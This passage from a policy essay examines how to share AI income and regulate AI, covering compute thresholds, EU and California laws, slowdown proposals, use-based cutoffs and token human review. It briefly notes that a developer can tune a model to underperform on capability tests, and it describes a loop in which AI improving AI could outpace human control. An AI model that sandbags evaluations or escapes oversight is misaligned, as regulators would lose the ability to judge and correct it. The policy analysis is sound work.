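That is nearly a tenth of American GDP, assuming a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, and over one and a half times what payroll taxes raise. A 10 percent token tax on Anthropic would raise $6.5 billion a year, or $25 per adult.

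The table shows how much income people would lose if labour's share of GDP fell from its usual 60 percent and the economy stayed the same size.

| Fall in labour's share of GDP | Income lost per year | Monthly payment per adult that would replace it | Part replaced by $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $3.2 trillion | $1,030 | 98% |
| 20 points | $6.4 trillion | $2,050 | 49% |
| 40 points | $12.8 trillion | $4,100 | 24% |

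The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because an equal payment would not be directed to the people who had lost the income. Somebody who lost a job paying $60,000 would get $12,000, and so would somebody who lost nothing. However, $3.1 trillion overstates the burden on taxpayers, because a government could tax the payment back from people with high incomes or use it to replace some existing benefits.

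Growth could matter more than either of these. If AI doubled GDP to $64 trillion while labour's share fell from 60 to 20 percent, wages would fall by $6.4 trillion, half the loss in the bottom row, and profits and other income from capital would rise by more than $38 trillion. Paying $1,000 a month would then cost less than 5 percent of GDP, so the government could afford it far more easily.

But the recipients' share of the economy would also have halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while a shrinking part of the economy responds to what they want. A payment that kept up with prices would prevent poverty but not relative disempowerment. It would have to grow as fast as GDP to preserve people's influence as customers, and Alaska's legislature has not even kept its dividend level with inflation.

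### Would shares give people more control?

Public ownership is an alternative to yearly payments out of taxes. A sovereign wealth fund, for example, is a government-owned investment fund like Alaska's. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would have the federal government take a 50 percent share in leading AI companies, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

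An appropriation lapses unless politicians renew it, whereas an owner keeps receiving a share of the profits until they pass a law to take it away. The owner's income also grows with the companies, without a new tax. If AI profits came to make up much of the economy, ownership would partly solve the problem of relative disempowerment.

Under Sanders's bill, however, the government would be the owner. Alaska has had public ownership for 50 years, and politicians cannot spend the fund's principal without changing the state constitution, yet residents still lost half their dividend in 2016. A national fund would leave Congress with the same choice between paying people and paying for everything else. It would also give the government a financial interest in the profits of the companies it regulates, because limits on automation, or rules that require human approval of important decisions, would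 reduce its income.

If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, it would need to hold $62 trillion to pay each adult $1,000 a month. A half share in the leading AI companies would be worth that much only if the companies were worth about $125 trillion in total. If they were worth $5 trillion, the fund could pay each adult $40 a month.

Legislators could instead give each adult shares in their own name. The United States constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, so the shares would be much harder to take away than a dividend that depends on a yearly vote. This protection would still depend on courts willing to enforce the rule, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property before. A company can also reinvest its profits and pay its shareholders nothing for years.

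Poor shareholders might have to sell their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold them cheaply to buyers who later controlled large parts of industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but shareholders could not then sell their shares to raise money in an emergency.

Shares usually carry votes as well as income, and votes give shareholders a say in what the company does, which cash payments cannot. If 260 million adults divided half of a company equally, each would hold one part in 520 million, so hardly anyone would have a reason to study its decisions. They would need representatives to vote for them, and would have to monitor those representatives. But an organised bloc with half the votes could stop a company from ending the requirement for human approval of its most important decisions, if its members wanted to.

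Adults who share in a company's profits might not vote to stop it from automating jobs. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 billion a year by replacing its customers' remaining staff. If half of that were divided equally among all US adults, each would get about $190. A worker about to lose a $60,000 salary would vote against the plan. Anyone whose job was safe or already gone would gain $190 by voting for it, and this group would grow with each round of automation.

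## The European and Californian cutoffs for training compute

Taxes and cash payments don't restrict which models AI companies build. Lawmakers who want to supervise model development have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws require developers above their cutoffs to study and report risks, but neither limits how large a model they may train.

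### What the two laws require

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the duties of a developer whose model exceeds the European cutoff: notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission start imposing fines a year later.

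California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Every "frontier developer" must publish a short report when it releases a model above the cutoff, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, about every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

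SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment involves no such incident, so a company could comply with the law without considering that risk. The European definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to society as a whole.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
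|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue level | None | Further duties above $500 million |
| Computing that counts | Pre-training, fine-tuning, making synthetic data | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
| Who can change the number | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | State legislature |

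The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the cutoff if it judges the model dangerous enough. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the state's definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but only a new law can make those changes. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that tell a company before training starts whether the law will apply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle.

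SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared it with New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

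The federal government had a cutoff before either state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May the Commerce Department also dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that used the same number. California's similar cutoff has outlasted both, perhaps partly because a statute is harder to repeal than an order.

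### How to count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, training uses about two operations per weight when the model reads the token and about four more to adjust the weight. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European cutoff and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

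The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 50,000 A100s would need more than ten weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. At 2024 rental prices, the computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and for a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million.

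These methods were designed for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because the later stages usually added around 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of, and because measuring every refined version would be burdensome.

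That advice is outdated, and California was right to count both pre-training and reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as having used about as much computing as pre-training. A model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is over the Californian cutoff, but would be well under it by Heim and Koessler's method.

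The European rules also count the compute used to create synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. If a company uses a large model to produce examples for training a smaller one, the smaller model might stay below the Californian cutoff even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a way to decide which models regulators should examine more closely. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before anyone has built the model, but they can test its abilities only afterwards. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets. A threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive.

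They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk through three imperfect correlations. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with the model's abilities, which correlate with the danger it poses. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with danger, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. They therefore want regulators to use compute to select models for testing, and to base the precautions a developer must take on the test results.

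The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the cutoffs in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker pointed out that small new models often beat much larger old ones. Better data, refinement after pre-training and more computation while a model answers can all improve performance without a larger training run, so a fixed cutoff would soon be out of date. Hooker recommended adjusting the cutoffs to each year's models and combining compute with other measures of risk.

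Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked how limited a role the cutoffs were meant to play. They agreed that compute might become a worse guide, but expected any change to be gradual. The change came faster than they expected. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching it with R1, built on DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training used less compute than either cutoff.

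Hooker was mostly right about the technology, but legislators have kept compute thresholds because the alternatives are harder to use. A test of a model's abilities comes too late to prevent a dangerous training run, and a developer can tune the model to do badly on it. A compute threshold can misclassify many models and still be useful as a first filter if the ones it misses are mostly harmless, but that condition is becoming harder to meet.

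### More models cross the cutoff

As computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it, a fixed cutoff applies to more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed such cutoffs. They projected that the computing available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models above each cutoff released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

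| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts always fell within its predicted range. It estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ for the end of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI had counted 24. By April 2025 there were about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. Both counts are compatible with the forecast, but they cover only its first few months.

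Later counts are much less certain, because most developers keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies, Epoch's counts are too high, and so is any forecast based on them.

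The forecast also doesn't directly measure regulators' workload, because some of the models will never go on sale in Europe and one company may release several. But even half of 165 would be a lot of models to examine closely, and many would be far behind the best ones by then.

### Capable models stay below it

Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The next table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ today, at that rate and at half that rate.

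| Years from now | Efficiency improves sixfold a year | Efficiency improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, a capability that now takes as much training compute as California's cutoff would take less than Europe's in about 15 months. The slower rate may be more realistic for small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, a method might make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Gains measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly small developers can copy them.

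Rising efficiency also makes a cutoff easier to avoid. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer who trained with less compute would get a worse model. That is still true at any given moment, but with efficiency rising sixfold a year, a developer who cut a run by 10 percent to stay under a cutoff would lose only about three weeks of progress. Few companies would bother to avoid California's present duties, which cost them little, but a law that imposed long delays or heavy costs would give them a much stronger reason.

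### Anthropic's disclosure and SB 53

In December 2026 Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that, according to a clarification on the social network X, the figure included reinforcement learning. If Anthropic counts operations the way California's law does, most of its 2026 models were not "frontier models" under that law.

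Anthropic itself is probably still a frontier developer, because a company qualifies by training a single model above the cutoff. The word "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded it, and the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that these include the strongest, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, which puts it in the upper tier.

But the duties apply only to models above the cutoff, so Anthropic does not have to publish a release report for a model below it or include that model in its risk plan. If such a model caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it, according to AGORA's text. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models anyway, so the public may lose nothing for now. A company that had only ever trained models below the cutoff would have no duties under the California law, however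 capable its models were.

The European cutoff probably still covers most of these models, since a model can use much less than 10²⁶ operations and remain above 10²⁵. California's legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, noting that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous and that this could require another law.

Legislators introduced one on 7 December 2026, three days after Kaplan's article. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes Assembly Bill 1 as SB 53 with stronger enforcement, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a cutoff of 10²⁵. The lower cutoff would bring many of the missing models back under the law. But a tenfold reduction offsets only 15 months of efficiency gains at Ho and colleagues' rate, and the bill could easily take a year to pass and come into force.

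### Cutoffs that move with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also studied a cutoff defined relative to the largest training run so far. For instance, a regulator could look at the largest existing model every three months and cover any new one trained with at least a tenth as much computing. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of roughly 6 to 35. If the rule covered only models trained with at least about a third as much computing as the largest, the median would be 6 to 8.

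A cutoff set at a tenth of the largest training run would keep the workload steady, but it assumes that a model is dangerous because its training compute is close to that of the largest run. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations can help somebody build a biological weapon. If the largest run then grows from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations, the cutoff rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and the rules no longer cover the next developer to train such a model. The model is as dangerous as before, and better methods will soon make it cheaper to reproduce.

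A relative cutoff also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to hide. Smaller developers might not find out whether the law covered them until a competitor disclosed its figures, which conflicts with California's aim of letting companies know before they start training.

The two kinds of drift require opposite corrections. A cutoff would have to rise to keep covering the same companies, because the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, but fall to keep covering the same capabilities, because efficiency improves perhaps sixfold a year. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that it was not obvious which way a cutoff should move. Lowering it makes more sense for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, though the regulator would then have to examine far more models. Some harms from AI also depend more on how many people use a model than on how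 much compute was used to train it.

### A reporting cutoff and a ceiling

Moving the cutoff from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would change which companies file reports. Those reports could strengthen a balancing loop if, for example, a regulator warned a company about a risk, or journalists read a published plan and embarrassed the company into improving it. Meadows ranked changing who has access to information above changing a parameter.

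A ceiling that forbids larger training runs would affect a feedback loop in which better AI models speed up the research that produces still better ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If this loop became strong enough, AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it, and human influence might disappear before the resistance Jedlička expects could form.

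A ceiling on the size of training runs would weaken only part of that loop. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, a model's effective compute grows 27-fold each year. Freezing the size of the largest run would leave the sixfold gain. That would remove a little under half of the yearly progress on a logarithmic scale, which is the usual way to measure such growth. The real reduction might be larger, since Davidson's point implies that some new methods only help in runs bigger than the ceiling would allow.

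The remaining progress comes from research, which uses computing power to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI researchers. Most of the recent proposals therefore try to limit both the size of the models companies train and how they use their computers for research.

### Proposals to slow the research loop

California's Senate Bill 27, introduced on the same day as Assembly Bill 1, would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into AI research. According to Mowshowitz, it would also require minimum spending on safety and make companies wait before using a new model for research. The state could later cap the speed of progress or the capabilities of models, and would decide when to change those limits. Senate Bill 11, introduced the same week, would impose an outright moratorium.

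In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) work out how a limit on research computing might operate. Each company would record what every job on its chips was for and publish the totals. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a limit and 20 percent with one. The company keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers, so it would lose less than under a ban.

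Lowering the research share from 66 to 20 percent cuts research computing by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total computing grew 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning project for AI as a whole, research computing would return to its original amount after about ten months and then keep growing as fast as before. To hold it constant, the government would have to cut the permitted share about fourfold every year or limit the total number of chips.

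A fixed waiting period, by contrast, would become more restrictive as AI sped up development, without anyone having to change it. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. If a company takes 180 days to produce a new generation, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 40 percent. If AI shortened the work to 60 days, the same wait would more than double the cycle. A company could weaken the effect by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger".

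OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss falls when a developer finds a better method as well as when it uses more chips, so a loss limit covers efficiency gains that a compute ceiling misses. But it doesn't cover gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and still build a much better AI researcher.

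Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would apply above 10²⁵ operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill follows Heim and Koessler's two-step design, which uses compute to select models for examination and then bases any action on the danger they pose. The bill would stop particular models but would not slow the loop as long as each new model passed.

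### Startups, large labs and hidden clusters

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations is too low. He wrote that the draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the cutoff.

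Sacks is right that startups can reach the cutoff, since a training run that size already cost only about $7 million in 2024. But Kaplan's disclosure undermines the comparison with 10²⁷, because some leading models used less than a tenth of that. "Most of Silicon Valley" is also hard to reconcile with a forecast of 165 models worldwide by the end of 2028. Most startups adapt models that other companies have trained, and SB 53 appears to exempt them by covering only developers who use that much computing themselves. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most of the rest from the expensive duties, but also any small company with a dangerous model.

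A related complaint is that the largest companies want rules that hurt their competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with freely available weights threaten their business. Mowshowitz replies that the Californian bills seriously restrict only frontier labs, which would be worse off as a result. Both points have some force because the effect depends on the type of rule. A low reporting cutoff could favour incumbents, since paperwork costs a large company proportionally less than a small one, whereas a cap on the share of computing used for research would hurt the largest labs most.

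Verification is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a ceiling. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not prove that a company had slowed down, because staff could label research as something else. They think auditors could use further checks to keep the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. That estimate is encouraging, but it comes from an analysis of possible tricks, not an audit of a real company. One OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites likes other parts of Senate Bill 27 but worries about limits on the share of computing.

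Companies and governments outside the agreement are even harder to check. backslashN considers Kaplan's disclosure bad news for an international slowdown, because plans for one assume that only large, monitored clusters of chips can train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on the level at which models become dangerous. For example, if Fable needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

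Running at full speed, 50,000 A100 chips would take more than ten weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster that size is hard to hide. After two more years of sixfold annual gains, 1,000 chips could do the same job in 15 weeks. Inspectors would then have to find a cluster one-fiftieth the size, so a ceiling would be much easier to enforce if governments agreed on it soon.

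## Cutoffs based on how widely AI is used

Training cutoffs apply to one model at a time, usually before its release. Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on training would let every organisation use existing models as much as it liked. Gradual disempowerment would come mostly from thousands of organisations giving ordinary models more to do, without needing to train any themselves. A cutoff aimed at that process would have to measure use, for example by counting the people a service reaches or the decisions AI makes.

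### Ten thousand employers

Suppose 10,000 employers each make 1,000 important decisions a year, such as whom to hire and which customers to refuse. AI makes 10 percent of these decisions at first, and each employer raises that share by 2 percentage points every year. That adds only 20 decisions a year at each employer, which hardly anyone outside would notice, but 200,000 across all of them. After 20 years AI makes half of the 10 million decisions, even though no employer made a large change in any one year and all of them could have used models below California's cutoff.

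*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms: each decision to delegate can be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions.

A cutoff for each employer would not help much. A law covering employers that let AI make more than half of their decisions would apply to nobody for 20 years and then to all 10,000 at once. A ban on handing over more than 5 percentage points of their decisions in a year would never apply. Real employers would move at different speeds, so a regulator would get some warning from the fastest, but those employers could fairly complain that the law singled them out for something their competitors were also doing.

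### Reaching users through developers

The best argument for rules for developers is that most of the 10,000 employers would buy their AI from a handful of companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. One rated developers "primarily responsible" for protecting human autonomy because they set a system's design, objectives and constraints. One software update could remove the human approval step at many firms, but another could restore it at all of them on the same day.

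For this to work, the law would have to regulate how customers use a model as well as how dangerous the model is. Developers would need at least four duties:

1. Report which kinds of decision customers use the models for, and how often a person approves the result.
2. Sell products with the approval step switched on for important decisions, and record when a customer switches it off.
3. Bind customers and resellers to the same rules by contract.
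4. Suspend customers who break them.

California's SB 53 imposes none of these duties. Developers could probably carry out part of the first already. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or making value judgements for them. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. However, among conversations on which users had left feedback, those with the potential for such harm became more common over time, and the researchers could not establish why. Users also rated these conversations more highly than others, so training models to win good ratings might make the problem worse.

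Measuring what employers do is harder. A developer that sees a request to rank 40 job applicants cannot tell whether a manager will read the applications afterwards. Developers also earn more when customers delegate more, so an independent party would have to check their reports.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell, but they work well only if the company running the model cooperates. Customers who retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards, and people who download a model and run it on their own computers may have no provider to report them. Duties on developers could therefore reach most ordinary employers but would miss some of those most determined to avoid oversight. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy much more than recording the size of a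 training run.

### A cutoff of 45 million users

The European Union already has a cutoff based on reach. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population, take on extra duties once the European Commission designates them. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that they must be independently audited every year and that the Commission can order them to act in a public security or health crisis.

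This number goes out of date more slowly than a compute cutoff. The European Commission has to adjust it if the EU's population changes by 5 percent from its 2020 level. The Commission's report on the *application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) notes that the population had grown by 2.7 million, well under 1 percent. By then the Commission had made 25 designations, more than it expected when it proposed the law. The shopping site Temu opened in the EU in April 2023, received its designation a year later and had 93.7 million users by October 2024.

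The same report, by the law's own enforcer, concludes that the cutoff is "well calibrated". It bases this on which services the law covers, not on whether they have become less harmful. A platform's influence doesn't change in any particular way when it reaches 45 million users, so the legal cutoff doesn't correspond to a known threshold in influence.

### What the duties have changed

The clearest change came in 2024, after TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid people to watch videos. The Commission opened a case in April, TikTok suspended the payments within days, and in August the company promised never to bring them back to the EU.

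Changing a service's main business has been slower. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless feed could put users on "autopilot". A fine could reach 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance earned the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In July the Commission made a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). In November the Commission was still telling TikTok to change its feed, and TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

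The fines so far have been much smaller than the maximum. The largest by July 2026 was €550 million, for AliExpress's failure to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The Commission fined Temu €200 million, and Temu agreed to a plan, much of which is further study, such as assessing the limits of its own moderation and whether its recommendations spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*). In November the Commission provisionally found that Temu's measures against illegal products were still inadequate (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

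In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether platforms behaved differently when the risk was high. They examined 1.58 billion decisions to remove or restrict content that the eight largest social media platforms reported between March and October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described extensive election measures in their risk reports, but no platform's pattern of decisions changed meaningfully around the vote. The platforms may have acted in ways that the database of these decisions does not show, because they fill it in themselves and often leave out useful details. If so, the law's main source of public evidence cannot show whether the law works.

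### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so these have not yet changed anything. OpenAI had reported about 120 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, so the designation came at least ten months after the service passed the cutoff.

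By then the search function had 159.1 million users, more than a third of the EU's population. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess it as a "related system". They also expect the designation to help outside researchers, who will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks to society. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

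Even a broader designation would miss most of what happens at the 10,000 employers. The Act counts people who use a service, which excludes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects. A model whose only customers were a few thousand companies could decide on loans, jobs and insurance claims for 45 million people. Counting the people its decisions affect would come closer to measuring its influence. But the developer does not know that number, so the companies using the model would have to report it.

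### Rules for particular kinds of decision

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, welfare benefits and policing. These rules depend on what a system does, regardless of how many people use it or how much computing its training took. They would cover an AI hiring tool at each of the 10,000 employers from the first applicant it screened. Developers must design such a system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it, and employers must assign competent staff to oversee it.

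None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts tools that only prepare a decision or perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. An employer could claim that a program that sorts job applications only prepares a decision, even if managers never looked past the first page of its results.

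European data protection law has applied a similar rule since 2018. People have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision or the person consents, but even then the person can usually demand human review. Because of the word "solely", companies can try to avoid the rule by adding a token human. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same year a court in Amsterdam found that staff involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers had been little more than symbolic.

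### Whether human review is a formality

Human review is often a formality. Poland used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help, and clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of its classifications. In the United States, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna disputed the account. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect.

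A counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each child. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that a fault had produced wrong scores for some children. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had their own information about each case and the authority to disagree with the software. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has much less chance of spotting a mistake.

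Setting a minimum number of reversals would not solve the problem. If an AI system is right 99 percent of the time, a careful reviewer should overrule it in about one of every 100 cases, but a bored reviewer could match that rate by overruling it at random. It would be better to test whether reviewers are paying attention, as airports do by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans. A regulator could, for example, plant 20 obvious errors among 1,000 loan decisions. A reviewer who caught 18 of them would be doing the job, but if the reviewer caught only two, the review would be a formality regardless of the company's rules.

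### Measuring AI's influence directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that a cutoff could use. The economic measures include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how much popular culture AI creates and how complex legislation has become. The table also lists the computing power used to run AI, which other researchers propose to limit.

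| Measure | Who could measure it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | National statistical offices | Record AI's output as the work of staff or ordinary software |
| Share of major decisions made mainly by AI | Auditors, or surveys of companies | Have a person sign whatever the AI recommends |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Banks and payment companies | Approve a huge budget in advance, or split payments |
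| Computing used to run AI | Cloud providers and chip inspectors | Spread the work over many sites, or use more efficient models |

Nobody knows a value of any of these at which people would lose control. Each also has problems of its own.

AI's share of GDP could stay small even if AI took over most of the work, because AI is cheap. At GPT-5's price, using AI for every task in OpenAI's GDPval test would cost about 0.2 percent of what people earn for the same work. The savings would show up as higher profits or lower prices, and statisticians would have to guess how much of these changes to credit to AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) collects public figures on AI investment, adoption, robots and energy use, but does not estimate AI's effect on GDP. Labour's share of GDP, which statisticians already publish, may be a better warning sign, though it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

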